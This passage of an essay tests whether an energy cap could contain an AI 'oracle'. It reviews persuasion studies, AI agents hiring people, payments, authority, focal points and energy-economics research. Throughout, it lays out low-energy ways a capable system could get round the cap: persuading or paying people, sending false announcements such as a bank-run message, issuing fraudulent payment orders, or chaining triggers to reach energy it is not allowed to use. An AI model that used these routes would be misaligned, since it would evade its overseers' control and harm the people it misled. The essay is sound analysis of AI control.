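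Locks that take a lot of energy to get through seem more promising for the cap. If a 1,000-tonne block had to be raised 40 metres, a system with only 100 kWh would fail, because that much energy can lift the block only about 37 metres. But the system could succeed if it were able to switch on somebody's crane. Because triggers can be chained, this kind of barrier is no stronger than the protection on every smaller energy store that could help to break it.

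Safeguards can also fail without anyone spending energy to overcome them. In 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms that were supposed to warn operators in Ohio in time to act. In 2013 the US stock exchanges' automatic halt for market-wide crashes applied only once the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%, so a 1% fall did not trigger it. About a month after the false AP message, Twitter introduced an optional second login step, a six-digit code sent to the user's phone. Typing the code takes almost no energy, and it keeps intruders out because they don't know it.

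Mayer thought that people naturally enjoy getting the largest results from the smallest means. He recalled spending free afternoons as a boy pressing the lever that opened a mill's sluice and set the machinery going. He saw the same urge in people who commit arson or wreck trains by rolling blocks of stone onto the rails. If people could blow up the Earth like a vessel full of dynamite, he wrote, there would always be somebody willing to do it, even if it meant their own death.

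Capping an AI system's free energy doesn't change how many large stores of energy a small trigger can release, or who can reach them. The practical task is to list the switches, accounts and machines the system could reach and restrict access to each one that could release a large store. Even then, a person can grant access to many of them, and a persuasive message may be enough to get that person to do so.

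## How cooperation puts other people's energy to work

A person who agrees to help supplies the energy for the job. Humanity uses about 60 kWh per person per day, counting all fuel and electricity, so two people on an ordinary day use more than the oracle's whole budget. A message that changes what they do that day redirects that energy, while the sender uses only the energy needed to write and send it.

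Physics sets the best possible exchange rate between one store of free energy and another, but it doesn't set how much work other people will do in return for the energy spent on a request. A stranger may ignore the same email that gets a whole weekend's work from a friend.

An AI system could get people's help by persuading them, paying them, using authority over them, or getting them to agree on a common plan. The system uses little energy in all four cases, but the practical limits differ.

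### Persuasion

Persuasion gives people a new belief or motive, and they then act on it with their own energy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models shift political opinions, using three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points towards the side they had to argue. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

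People can change their opinion without doing anything to help, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, which meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause, and persuading such people to act may be enough for someone looking for helpers.

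*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

| Persuader | Hourly pay | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | 4.7 |
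| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 |
| AI | none | about 13 |

A prompt uses about a quarter of a watt-hour, so a ten-prompt conversation uses about 2.5 watt-hours, and the oracle's 100 kWh is enough for about 40,000 such conversations. The listener's brain runs at 20 watts, so it uses 3 watt-hours in nine minutes, slightly more than the AI. If people responded as they did in the petition experiments, those conversations would produce between 5,000 and 8,000 extra signatures.

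The hard part would be getting 40,000 people to talk. At nine minutes each, they would give 6,000 hours of attention. Paying them £12 an hour would cost £72,000, compared with about £25 for the electricity. The participants in all these experiments were paid volunteers, and the petition study suggests that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle. Messaging platforms also check who is sending messages, and a rival with the same model can argue the other side just as cheaply. The effects also fade. In the debaters' experiment, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

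Persuasion depends only loosely on energy, so a smaller energy budget would not make an AI system much less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just telling it to be persuasive, added 2.3 points.

In one version of the debaters' experiment, the AI had to write at human length and speed, about 55 words per reply instead of 294. Its effect on opinion fell from about 14 points to just under 10. Electricity use is roughly proportional to the number of words written, so the short replies probably used about a fifth of the energy but kept 70% of the effect. A system short of energy could therefore shift opinion more in total by writing short replies to five times as many people.

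An AI system could also persuade people without a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, and a system has to write such a message only once, however many people read it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that a recorded video of a human advocate, at most a minute long, had about two-thirds of the effect of a chatbot conversation.

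### Payment and prices

Payment transfers a claim on other people's goods and work. A message that moves $70 million between bank accounts takes as much energy as one that moves $70. A buyer's limits are how much money they have, whether anyone will sell, and the law, which requires banks to check who their customers are and to block some payments.

An AI system can use a little energy to raise money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. At the AI's rate, 40,000 conversations would raise about £8,500. People give away a small bonus more readily than their own savings, so this estimate is generous outside the experiment. But £8,500 would buy about 34,000 kWh of electricity, 340 times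 the energy used to raise it, or hire several hundred people for an errand.

The energy cap therefore needs a cap on money beside it, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Money also affects people the buyer never deals with. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. In his example, somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and people who use tin start to use less of it or switch to substitutes. Demand for the substitutes then rises, so their users adjust too. Hardly any of these people know what happened to the tin, and they need to know only the prices of what they use.

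Hayek marveled that tens of thousands of people change what they do in this way "without an order being issued". This is a problem for an energy cap because a system with enough money could use a fraction of a watt-hour to send a purchase order for a lot of tin, and that would change how smelters, can makers and shippers use energy in many countries.

Prices are a clumsy way to control people, though. A buyer can't choose who responds to a price change or how, and other buyers and sellers may cancel it out. A small purchase in a large market has almost no effect.

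### AI agents that hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace where a program can search for workers, post a job and pay for it without a person using the website. Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but far fewer jobs have been done.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 public listings on the site on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers, at a median of $25 per worker, and had attracted 50,953 applications. Only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no places filled. Software had posted 99 of the listings, though a person may have been directing it. One account, named after a coding assistant, was posting parts of larger jobs for people to do.

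By the end of May the market had grown a little. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings, just under half of which required somebody to act in the physical world. The site's labels attributed 72 of the 779 to an agent or bot, and these came from only 20 account names. The labels are poor evidence of whether a person or software posted a listing, because in February the site had labelled nearly every listing "human", including all 99 that software had posted. Two rival marketplaces had one listing in total.

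The jobs are mostly small. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes one in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. In Budapest, a Hungarian artist trying out RentAHuman hired someone for $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents still post most of the listings.

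This is good evidence that an agent can hire someone, but only weak evidence that agents often do so on their own initiative. Energy isn't what limits them. If writing and posting a job takes one watt-hour, 100 kWh is enough to post 100,000 jobs. Paying for those jobs at the Budapest fee would cost $7 million.

The law may also slow such hiring. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an agent usually works for a company or a developer, so there is normally somebody to hold responsible. It also argues that the law isn't ready for agents as employers. A worker who sees only the description of an errand may not know what it is for.

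### Authority

Authority works through an agreement that people have already made, usually by taking a job. An air traffic controller tells the pilot of a 70-tonne airliner to climb 300 metres. A 50-watt transmitter sends the instruction in five seconds, using 250 joules. The airline's fuel supplies the energy to lift the aircraft, about 2 × 10⁸ joules, or 57 kWh. A passenger who shouted the same words through the cockpit door would use about as little energy, but the pilot would not climb.

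Whether people follow an instruction depends on the sender's position, which no amount of energy can provide. Recipients can also enforce limits on the sender's authority. A pilot may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and an employee may refuse an illegal one.

An AI system has authority over people only where someone has granted it, and a few companies have begun to grant it. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's experiments in how agents hire and coordinate workers. Authority over other AI systems is much more common. Coding agents routinely start other agents and give them parts of a job, and those agents seldom refuse.

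### Agreement on a common plan

Sometimes people already want to act together and lack only a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people, mostly around New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point, which works because each person expects the others to expect it.

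A message can create a focal point, such as a time and place to meet, where none existed. If a thousand people share a grievance, "Noon on Saturday, in front of the town hall" may be enough to bring them together, without any argument or offer of money. Writing the message takes a fraction of a watt-hour, however many people turn up.

For this to work, people have to know that the others have received the message too. The political scientist Michael Chwe describes a soap opera that affected villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where each listener knew that the others were hearing it too. The content was the same in every case, and playing it took roughly the same energy.

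Competing messages can ruin a focal point. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to pick a place to meet. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. A second announcement naming another square could split a crowd in the same way, and it would take no more energy than the first.

### Capping the helpers as well

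Helpers also run on a finite amount of energy. The cap could therefore cover the system and everyone who acts for it, which would also answer the objection that a system could build a helper whose energy use falls outside its budget.

Counting helpers' energy against the budget works for some helpers. If an agent starts ten other agents on its operator's machines, the operator can count all eleven against the same 100 kWh. Hired workers' energy is harder to count, but it can be roughly estimated. The person with the sign in Budapest used about 0.2 kWh of food energy in two hours. If they also drove ten kilometres each way, the petrol held about 13 kWh, so the budget would cover seven such jobs. A rule like this would have some value because it would stop a system from hiring a fleet of excavators.

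It breaks down with people who never signed a contract. The 40,000 people in the conversations use an average of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 100 megawatts together. If all of that counted, they would use up the budget in 3.6 seconds. If only the energy they used because of the conversation counted, we would face the baseline problem again, because we would have to work out what each person would have done otherwise.

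It is impossible to list everyone who helps an AI system by responding to prices or public announcements. Hayek doubted that months of investigation could identify the people who respond to a shortage of tin. Nobody knows in advance who will read a public message, or whom the readers will tell. To be sure of including every helper, the cap would have to cover everyone the system might influence, which would mean rationing the public's energy.

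Suppose a perfect meter on every person could count the energy they use in response to an AI system towards that system's cap. The system announces that a local bank is about to fail, and 1,000 customers walk 500 metres to the nearest branch and back to withdraw their savings. Walking a kilometre takes about 0.06 kWh of food energy, so the bank run uses about 60 kWh and stays within the cap. Sending the same people to a blood donation centre next door would have used the same amount.

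The meters also couldn't show whether the announcement was true, because a false sentence takes no more electricity to write than a true one of the same length. In the debaters' experiment, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Operators can restrict each route more directly by limiting how many people a system may contact, how much money it may spend and whom it may instruct. Those limits would at least make the false announcement harder to spread, whereas the energy cap would allow it. The cap would also forbid sending a truckload of blankets 500 km to flood victims, because the truck would burn 1,500 kWh of diesel.

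## Checking the idea against attempts to measure economic value in energy

A defender of the cap could call the false announcement an exception and say that, across everything people do, energy and results go together. People have been testing versions of that claim for about a century. If energy were a common measure of results, the energy used to make goods should track their price, a country's energy use should track its output, and a society's energy should track its power over others.

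### Energy as money

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Frederick Soddy argued in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926) that real wealth comes from using energy to turn materials into useful things. Food rots and buildings decay, but a debt can grow at compound interest forever because it is only a number. Soddy wanted to reform banking, not to price goods in joules.

The Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the North American economy, wanted to replace money with energy certificates. Technocracy Inc.'s pamphlet *The Energy Certificate* (1938) calls energy "the only common denominator" of goods and services and describes how the certificates would work.

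1. Engineers would measure all the energy the continent used in a period. They would subtract what went into running and expanding industry and into public services such as local transport and basic housing.
2. Every adult over 25 would receive an equal share of the rest, and younger people would get an allowance.
3. Each purchase would deduct the energy used to make the item. On the pamphlet's sample certificate, a steelworker with 13,090 units spends 23 and has 13,067 left.

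Nobody could have sold, lent, saved or given away a certificate, and each would have expired after 14 or 15 months. The scheme was never tried, so it gives no evidence on whether energy works as a price, but its rules are one way to stop people trading around a limit. The certificates would have been hard to convert because the rules banned transfers and recorded every purchase, and the same rules would have had that effect on a ration book counted in loaves of bread.

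### Emergy and its conversion factors

The ecologist Howard Odum thought that plain joules were the wrong unit, because a joule of sunlight, a joule of coal and a joule of electricity are not equally useful. His alternative, emergy, is all the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, that went directly or indirectly into making something. Its unit is the solar emjoule. To convert ordinary joules into emergy, one multiplies them by a factor called a transformity:

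emergy = available energy × transformity

Sunlight has a transformity of 1 by definition. Odum put coal at roughly 40,000 and electricity at roughly 170,000. A power station burns about three joules of coal for each joule of electricity, which would account for 120,000 of the 170,000. The other 50,000 represents the station and the goods and services that keep it running. By these figures, 100 kWh of electricity carries about 6 × 10¹³ solar emjoules, and 100 kWh of coal carries about a quarter as much.

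*Energy Analysis Overview of Nations* (1983) applied this kind of accounting to whole countries, including Brazil, India, Poland and the United States. Dividing a country's yearly emergy by its output in money gives an exchange rate. This rate changes over time, although Odum (1991) argued that "unchanging physical measures" would make economic planning more predictable. Resilience's *Energy, ecology, and economics revisited* reproduces a calculation in which the emergy behind each dollar of world output has fallen by about a third since 1970. The article treats the fall as a loss in the value of money, but it could also mean that people have learned to make more from the same resources.

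Emergy would be a poor unit for a cap in any case, because it measures the energy used to make a thing, not what the thing can do. A working pump and a broken one of the same model have the same emergy.

### Costanza's test on the US economy

The best-known test of whether prices follow energy is a 1980 paper in *Science* by Robert Costanza, who had studied under Odum. He compared the energy each sector of the US economy used with the dollar value of what it sold.

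The energy a sector burns itself is a bad guide to the energy behind its products. A law firm burns little fuel, but it buys flights, paper and computers that took energy to make. Costanza therefore used embodied energy, which includes the energy behind everything a sector buys. The data came from input–output tables, which record how many dollars' worth of goods each sector buys from every other. For each sector,

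energy burned directly + energy embodied in purchases = energy embodied in sales

Suppose a bakery burns 100 kWh of gas and buys $20 worth of flour that embodies 10 kWh per dollar. The bread then embodies 300 kWh, or 6 kWh per dollar if it sells for $50. The figure for flour depends on what the mill and the farm bought, so the method uses one such equation for every sector and solves them together. If prices were exactly proportional to embodied energy, every sector would have the same number of kilowatt-hours per dollar.

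In *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, Costanza recalls finding almost no correlation between dollars and direct energy use. Embodied energy correlated no better at first. A strong correlation appeared after he added solar energy and treated households and government as producers. In this accounting, households sell labour, government sells services in return for taxes, and the energy embodied in everything households consume counts as the energy used to produce their labour.

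The ecologist Robert Herendeen had challenged this result, then worked on it with Costanza. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, analysed 87 sectors in 1963, 1967 and 1972, counting only fossil, nuclear and hydroelectric energy. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in dollar output that a straight line based on embodied energy accounts for. In 1967 it was 0.87 across the 85 sectors other than households and government, but it fell to 0.39 when they stopped counting labour and government services as inputs. Adding the household and government sectors to the comparison raised it from 0.87 to 0.98, but those two are so large that they largely determine the line.

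Lavine and Butler (1982) found even closer fits in *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*. They converted all energy to sunlight and reported that this measure might explain 92% to 99% of the variation between 87 sectors and 95% to 99% of the variation in the whole economy between 1929 and 1976.

These percentages make the link between energy and dollar value look stronger than it is, because larger sectors both sell more and use more of nearly everything. Energy per dollar is a stricter test because it adjusts for size. In Costanza and Herendeen's results for 1967, with labour and government included, a dollar of real estate services embodied about 9 kWh, while a dollar of paving embodied about 155 kWh.

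### The objections, and a test with invented wages

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had insisted that matter counts as well as energy, also rejected energy as a measure of value. In 1979 he argued that prices must cover the services of workers, land and machines, so they could match energy content only if those services were free. Counting the energy households consume as an input to labour partly answers this, but the economist Herman Daly objected that people do not eat, travel and heat their homes just to produce labour. He argued that consumption is the purpose of the economy, so treating it as a production cost reverses means and ends. Costanza and Herendeen replied that the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. They thought it reasonable to count household consumption when adding up the energy an economy has already used, but left open whether to do so when predicting the future.

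In 1982 the economist David Huettner objected that the method counted some energy twice, which Costanza disputed in a reply the same year. Huettner also argued, as Herendeen had, that the correlation was an artefact. Wages typically make up 30% to 50% of a sector's costs, and adding one large input that every sector buys is bound to make their energy per dollar converge.

Costanza and Herendeen tested this by replacing the actual wage figures for 1967 with invented ones. If any large labour input produced the correlation, the invented figures should have produced it too. The last column below shows how much energy per dollar varied between sectors, as a fraction of the average.

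| Labour input given to each sector | R² | Variation in energy per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 1.02 |
| Actual | 0.866 | 0.64 |
| In proportion to value added | 0.832 | 0.65 |
| Same share of all inputs | 0.457 | 0.97 |
| "Mirror image" (high where the actual input is low) | 0.013 | 1.22 |

The correlation disappeared with the mirror-image wages, so a large labour input does not guarantee a good fit. Costanza and Herendeen concluded that the relationship was real.

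The test does not rule out a narrower version of the objection. The method gives every dollar of wages the same embodied energy, about 23 kWh in 1967, whoever earns it. A sector's energy total therefore includes its wage bill multiplied by a constant, and its wage bill is also a large part of the value of what it sells. Using invented wages removes this overlap, so it would worsen the fit even if energy had nothing to do with prices.

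Costanza later settled on a more modest reading, that the method measures energy cost, not energy value. In a working market, prices tend to move towards costs, so a good measure of total cost will correlate with price. This is a reasonable defence of the result, but it gives little support to an energy cap. A cap makes sense only if energy limits what someone can do with a thing, and we can't learn that from its production cost.

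### Useful work and a century of growth

Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr asked whether energy explains why economies grow. Standard theory calculates output from capital and labour. But US output grew much faster than either over the twentieth century, so economists multiply that calculated output by a term for "technical progress", which rises over time for reasons the theory does not explain.

In *Accounting for growth*, Ayres and Warr (2005) first tried adding energy or exergy as a third input. They still needed the extra term, because output had also grown faster than energy use. They then replaced exergy with useful work, which is the exergy entering the economy multiplied by the efficiency of its conversion. A car's useful work is only the work it does against air and rolling resistance, a small part of the exergy in its petrol, and a horse's is about 4% of the exergy in its feed. Efficiency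 rose a great deal over the century, and by 1998 generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took about a tenth of the fuel it had taken in 1900.

Their model has the form

Y = A U exp[aL/U − b(L + U)/K]

where Y is output, U is useful work, L is labour, K is capital, and A, a and b are constants. If all three inputs double, the ratios inside the brackets stay the same and output doubles. Because A is constant, nothing in the formula stands for unexplained progress.

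The model followed US output closely from 1900 to about 1975, apart from disturbances such as the world wars. With output measured as a multiple of its 1900 level, the mean squared error was 0.9 using useful work and 34.5 using raw exergy. A cap on raw exergy intake would therefore limit the quantity that predicted output badly.

After 1975 output grew faster than the model predicted, and by the end of the century about 12% of the growth since then was unexplained. Ayres and Warr suggested that either the energy savings prompted by the oil crises or information technology might be responsible. In *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth*, Warr and Ayres (2012) then split capital into information technology and everything else. The revised model also explained US growth after 1975, and they extended it to Japan. Since the extra variable was chosen to fill a known gap, the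 better fit is only mild evidence that information technology was responsible. The result is consistent with the example of the ships' routes, which also suggested that information can raise output without a matching rise in energy.

*Accounting for growth* also gives good reason to distrust close fits of this kind. An endnote compares three simple models of US growth, of which the energy models were fitted to the years 1929 to 1969.

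| Inputs | R² | Weight on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and energy | 0.999 | capital 0.03, energy 0.98 |
| Capital and electricity | 0.995 | capital 0.99, electricity close to zero |
| Capital and labour | 0.995 | capital 0.23, labour 0.85 |

One model attributes nearly everything to energy and another leaves energy out, yet both fit the data almost perfectly. Capital, labour, energy and output all rose over the period, and quantities that rise together are easy to fit to one another. Ayres and Warr accept that measures of fit cannot show which model is best.

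The statistics also do not establish whether growth makes people use more energy or cheap energy causes growth. *Accounting for Growth* (Ayres and Warr, 2002), the working paper that preceded the article, mentions a third possibility, that something else causes both. Economists have tested whether changes in energy use come before changes in output. The direction was unclear when they measured energy by its heat content, but changes in energy use seemed to come first when they gave more weight to more valuable fuels.

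Many economists doubt that energy matters as much as Ayres and Warr think, because energy suppliers receive so little of national income. Payments to the owners of extracted resources make up perhaps 3% or 4% of US output. In the standard theory, an input's share of income shows how much output depends on it, so 10% less energy would reduce output by only about 0.4%. Ayres and Warr reply that this holds for an imaginary economy that makes one product in one step. In a real economy, they argue, each later stage of production adds value to what earlier stages made with the energy, so output depends on energy far more than one would expect from its price. If the standard theory is right, energy is a weak limit even on a whole economy.

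Energy use per unit of economic output has also been falling. *Energy Use and Economic Development* covers a century of industrial growth in Austria, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Exergy use per unit of output fell continuously in all four countries, while useful work per unit of output rose until the early 1970s and has fallen since. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2025* reports that world energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024 while the world economy grew by 3.2%, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 1%.

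### Energy and power over other people

People who want to restrain an AI system worry more about power than about prices or output. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), the social critic Ivan Illich argued that once a society uses more than a certain amount of energy per person, some people gain power over others, however clean or plentiful the energy is. He therefore wanted to cap energy use per person.

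Illich's main example was transport. By his count, a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, sitting in traffic and earning the money to pay for the car, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is 4.7 miles an hour, hardly faster than walking. The roads built for cars had also pushed homes, shops and jobs further apart, so people without cars lost time as well. Illich argued that once vehicles went faster than about 15 miles an hour, one person could save time only by making someone else lose it.

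Illich's case is an argument rather than a measurement, and the figure of 4.7 miles an hour depends on counting the hours worked to pay for the car. But his ceiling usefully differs from a cap on a single AI system because it applies to everybody. A message could not set trucks or private aircraft moving if nobody had them, but a cap on one system leaves other people's vehicles available to respond to its messages. Messages would still have some power under Illich's ceiling, since the customers in the bank run went on foot.

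The historian Ian Morris tried to measure societies' power to get things done. His index of social development, published in *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), starts with the energy people capture, including food, fuel and raw materials. Morris did not think energy was enough, so he added three other measures: organisation (using the size of the largest city), information technology and the capacity to make war. Each of the four measures has a maximum of 250 points, which goes to the leading region in 2000.

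In Morris's figures, war-making capacity varies much more than energy capture. In 2000 the most developed part of the West captured about 230,000 kilocalories (270 kWh) per person per day and the most developed part of the East about 104,000, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Morris put the ratio in war-making capacity at 20 to 1. Within the West, energy capture per person grew about two and a half times between 1900 and 2000, while war-making capacity grew fifty times.

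The military scores are rough judgements that another historian might halve or double, but doubling the East's score would still leave a ratio of 10 to 1. For most of history, energy supplies the great bulk of Morris's totals, though partly because he set the scale by the cities, computers and weapons of 2000. Energy may well have been a fair proxy for power when armies marched on foot, but it is a much worse one for societies with guided missiles and computer networks, which are the societies that would be using an energy cap.

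### From whole economies to a single system

Suppose energy and output were perfectly correlated across whole economies. Humanity uses about 175 trillion kWh a year and produces output worth very roughly $110 trillion, which is 1.6 kWh per dollar. The oracle's 100 kWh would then correspond to about $60 of output. This doesn't mean the oracle could get hold of only $60.

One reason is that a system can acquire things without producing them. On a generous estimate, 100 kWh of persuasive conversation could raise £8,500 in donations, which is more than 150 times $60. A donation adds nothing to economic output, because the recipient gains exactly what the donors lose. Economic totals cancel out such transfers, but a capped system would seek them. Similarly, if a system redirects a truck, national energy statistics record the same diesel use regardless of who chose the destination.

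A whole economy also contains nearly everyone it could get help from. If everyone's energy supply halved overnight, people could not make up the loss by asking their neighbours, who would be short too. Output would probably fall, though economists disagree about how far. A single AI system with an energy cap could still seek help from the people and machines around it that have no cap.

Averages are also a poor guide to how much value a system can get from its energy if it can choose where to use it. The 17-fold gap between paving and real estate hardly affects a correlation across 85 sectors, but a system would get more value for its energy by avoiding paving. Costanza and Herendeen warn that their result may not hold for individual transactions, and compare it to the gas laws, which describe large numbers of molecules rather than single ones. A system that chooses its transactions would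 be like Maxwell's demon, which gets its advantage by picking out single molecules.

The economic evidence does support using an energy cap against one kind of plan, in which a system tries to build factories by itself, without buying or borrowing anything or persuading anyone to help. Making steel, cement or chemicals takes a lot of energy in every country and every decade, so such a system would run out of energy very early. The cap restrains a system to the extent that it has to produce what it needs itself.

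Better evidence would come from giving one system several energy budgets, leaving it free to use money, accounts and people, and measuring how much less it achieved with the smaller budgets. The persuasion experiments come closest to this. In them, the AI kept most of its influence when it had to write much shorter replies.

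## Setting the number

An energy cap does restrain a system that has to make everything itself, so somebody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours to allow. The figure has to leave room for useful work and rule out serious harm:

most demanding useful task < cap < least demanding disaster

The proposal to limit a region's entropy production includes a conjecture that such a gap exists, at least between economically useful tasks and an existential disaster, one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's future. At room temperature, heat is proportional to the entropy it produces, so a test can use kilowatt-hours.

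### Useful and harmful tasks on one scale

Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kWh of electricity, and heating a house through a cold winter takes very roughly 10,000 kWh. AI companies publish little about the energy behind long research tasks, but users can estimate it. For *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of logs from Claude Code, a tool in which a language model plans, writes and runs programs on its own. On the busiest day, several agents working in parallel on a large geospatial analysis used about 11 kWh, give or take a factor of two.

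A fraudulent payment order and a false public message are both short replies, at about a quarter of a watt-hour each.

| Task | Energy | How many 100 kWh covers | What may come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting a tonne of aluminium | 14,000 kWh | less than 1% of one | a tonne of metal |
| Heating a house for a winter | 10,000 kWh | 1% of one | a warm family |
| A day of AI research with several agents | 11 kWh | 9 | a large analysis |
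| Answering a medical question correctly | 0.00025 kWh | 400,000 | a life saved |
| Fraudulent payment order | 0.00025 kWh | 400,000 | the loss of whatever is in the account |
| False public message | 0.00025 kWh | 400,000 | anything from nothing to a market panic |

No energy cap can allow the useful tasks in the table while ruling out the harmful ones. The tasks at the top of the table harm hardly anyone, while the false tweet of 2013 briefly took $136 billion off share prices. If a cap lets a system heat one house, it also allows 40 million false messages. Preventing even one false message would require a cap too low for the medical answer.

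Dropping the smelter and the house doesn't rescue the conjecture, because an oracle's useful output and its harmful output are both text.

A serious attack takes more planning than one message, and so does useful work of the same kind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists things AI agents can already do at great expense, including finding nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The agents also checked the flaws and drafted repairs. An attacker would run the same search but skip the repairs, so the harmful version would take slightly less energy than the useful one.

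The conjecture was about existential disasters, not fraud or false messages. Nobody knows how little energy such a disaster would take. The conjecture holds only if *every* route to disaster takes a lot of energy. A single low-energy route through triggers, other people or stolen access would refute it, and a capable system with bad goals would be looking for that route.

### Harms that do take a lot of energy

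For some harms the conjecture is right by an enormous margin. One such harm is an oracle turning the planet into computing hardware. Just lifting the top centimetre of the Earth's land by one metre would take about 8 billion kWh, or 80 million times the oracle's budget. Making steel from ore takes about 6 kWh per kilogram, so the oracle could make about 17 kilograms. The steel for 10,000 one-tonne machines would take 60 million kWh.

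The cap also stops the oracle from training a more capable successor from scratch. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy used in the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. AI companies also put many times as much computation into experiments and abandoned models as into final runs. If a run took 50 million kWh over three months, the oracle's budget would last for about the first 16 seconds. The cap doesn't stop the oracle from copying an existing model, which at five joules per gigabyte would take about 0.0014 kWh for a model of 1,000 gigabytes.

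Even harmful construction may need no more energy than the system's useful job, if that job is large. A big aluminium smelter makes perhaps 500,000 tonnes a year and uses 7 billion kWh. An AI system that runs the smelter needs an energy budget that large, which would also be enough to make the steel for a million one-tonne machines. The conjecture therefore holds for harms that need large-scale construction or computation, as long as the system's own job is small.

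This suggests basing the limit on how much energy useful work takes. Operators can measure that, but nobody can measure the least energy a disaster would take. Operators still have to choose a level, because useful work varies a lot. Hausfather's agents used 3 kWh on an average day and 11 kWh on the busiest. A daily cap of 3 kWh would interrupt a good deal of legitimate work, while one of 11 kWh would leave 8 kWh spare on an average day, enough for 32,000 short replies.

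### The same number allows more every year

The amount of computing an AI system can do within a 100 kWh limit changes from month to month, while the weight it can lift with that energy stays the same.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurement of energy per prompt from inside a large AI company. Google measured the energy used by the machines that run Gemini, its AI assistant, and divided it among the prompts they answered. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips used 0.14 of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, machines waiting in reserve 0.02, and cooling and power conversion another 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres gave 0.10 watt-hours. Both figures leave out training, the outside network and the user's own device.

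A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy, or about 7.9 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. The 33-fold drop doesn't measure the change for a fixed task, because Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and used the average for whichever model answered the middle prompt. If a company moves most of its users to a smaller model, this median can drop sharply even if no model has become more efficient.

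Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, came closer to holding the task fixed. They put about a million questions to language models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation, and compared the best pairing of model and chip from 2023 with the best from 2025. The share of questions answered successfully rose from 23% to 71%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, and accuracy per joule, which also accounts for the time each answer takes, rose 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of about 3 to both figures. Better chips contributed a factor of 1.7 to accuracy per watt and 5.9 to accuracy per joule, mostly because they finished sooner. Over those two years, then, a fixed limit in watts would have loosened about fivefold, and one in kilowatt-hours about eighteenfold.

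Later estimates for short chatbot prompts are close to Google's. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* puts the median query to a large, efficiently run model at 0.31 watt-hours, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60. Ostrovsky gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot in 2026, which is higher than Google's figure at least partly because it includes a share of the energy for developing the model. Agents use far more energy per prompt. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts over eight weeks set off more than 14,000 separate runs of the model and used about 170 kWh, or 150 watt-hours per prompt. About 96% of the tokens came from the model rereading its own earlier work at every step, and 0.4% were text the model generated.

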